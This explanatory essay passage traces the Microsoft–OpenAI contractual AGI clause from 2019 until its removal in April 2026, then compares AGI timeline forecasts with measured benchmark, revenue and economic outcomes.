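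### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, the word "AGI" also had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that Microsoft's rights would end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the later wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

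By 2023, VentureBeat reported, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were to decide whether the company had reached AGI. They would use roughly the definition in its charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore end the other party's rights under the contract by interpreting the word "most". A system that beat humans at half of all tasks would have been very hard for lawyers to classify, because a slightly different weighting of tasks would have moved it across the line.

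The companies apparently had a second test, which they had not made public. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under their 2023 agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than a share of all work, but it has little to do with generality or transformation. A narrow system that chose advertisements very well might pass, and a general one might fail if competitors sold something equally good and drove the price down to cost. Even if OpenAI earned the $100 billion in one year, it would be less than 0.1% of world output.

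The companies changed the process in October 2025 so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. If the panel had confirmed AGI, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud. It would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to expire in 2030 anyway. But it would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so confirmation would no longer have cut it off completely.

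The Decoder points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, about two months before this agreement. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying their contract to AGI on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

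Less than five months later, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the old terms, an official declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. By September those terms had changed, and Brockman's personal opinion had no effect on the contract.

### Which thresholds would have helped

In 2026, AI resolved dozens of famous mathematical problems and took over much of the programming at leading laboratories, while it still failed most freelance projects. Someone who had tracked only forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task would have had no warning of this. The Metaculus question has the same weakness, because a system can change a field without having every ability the question requires.

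Forecasts of single, measurable abilities were also wrong, but people found out quickly. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. He says his forecasts improved once he noticed that he was underestimating the trend.

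But someone can forecast a test score well without knowing what the score means. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Epoch AI similarly argues that forecasters who expect human-level AI late may expect slow progress on tests, or may expect fast progress but think the tests are a poor guide to everything else.

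Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd notes, and there has been none. Karger and colleagues found similar caution about the next few years among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%, compared with the 2% that official and private forecasters typically assume for the medium term.

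Economic growth is the right measure of whether AI has been transformative, but it shows up late, and a government that waited for it would have no time to prepare. Revenue rises sooner. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Milestones tied to a particular consequence can give even earlier warning if someone outside the laboratory can check them. One example is the AI Futures Project's question of whether a laboratory would rather give up its engineers or its AI.
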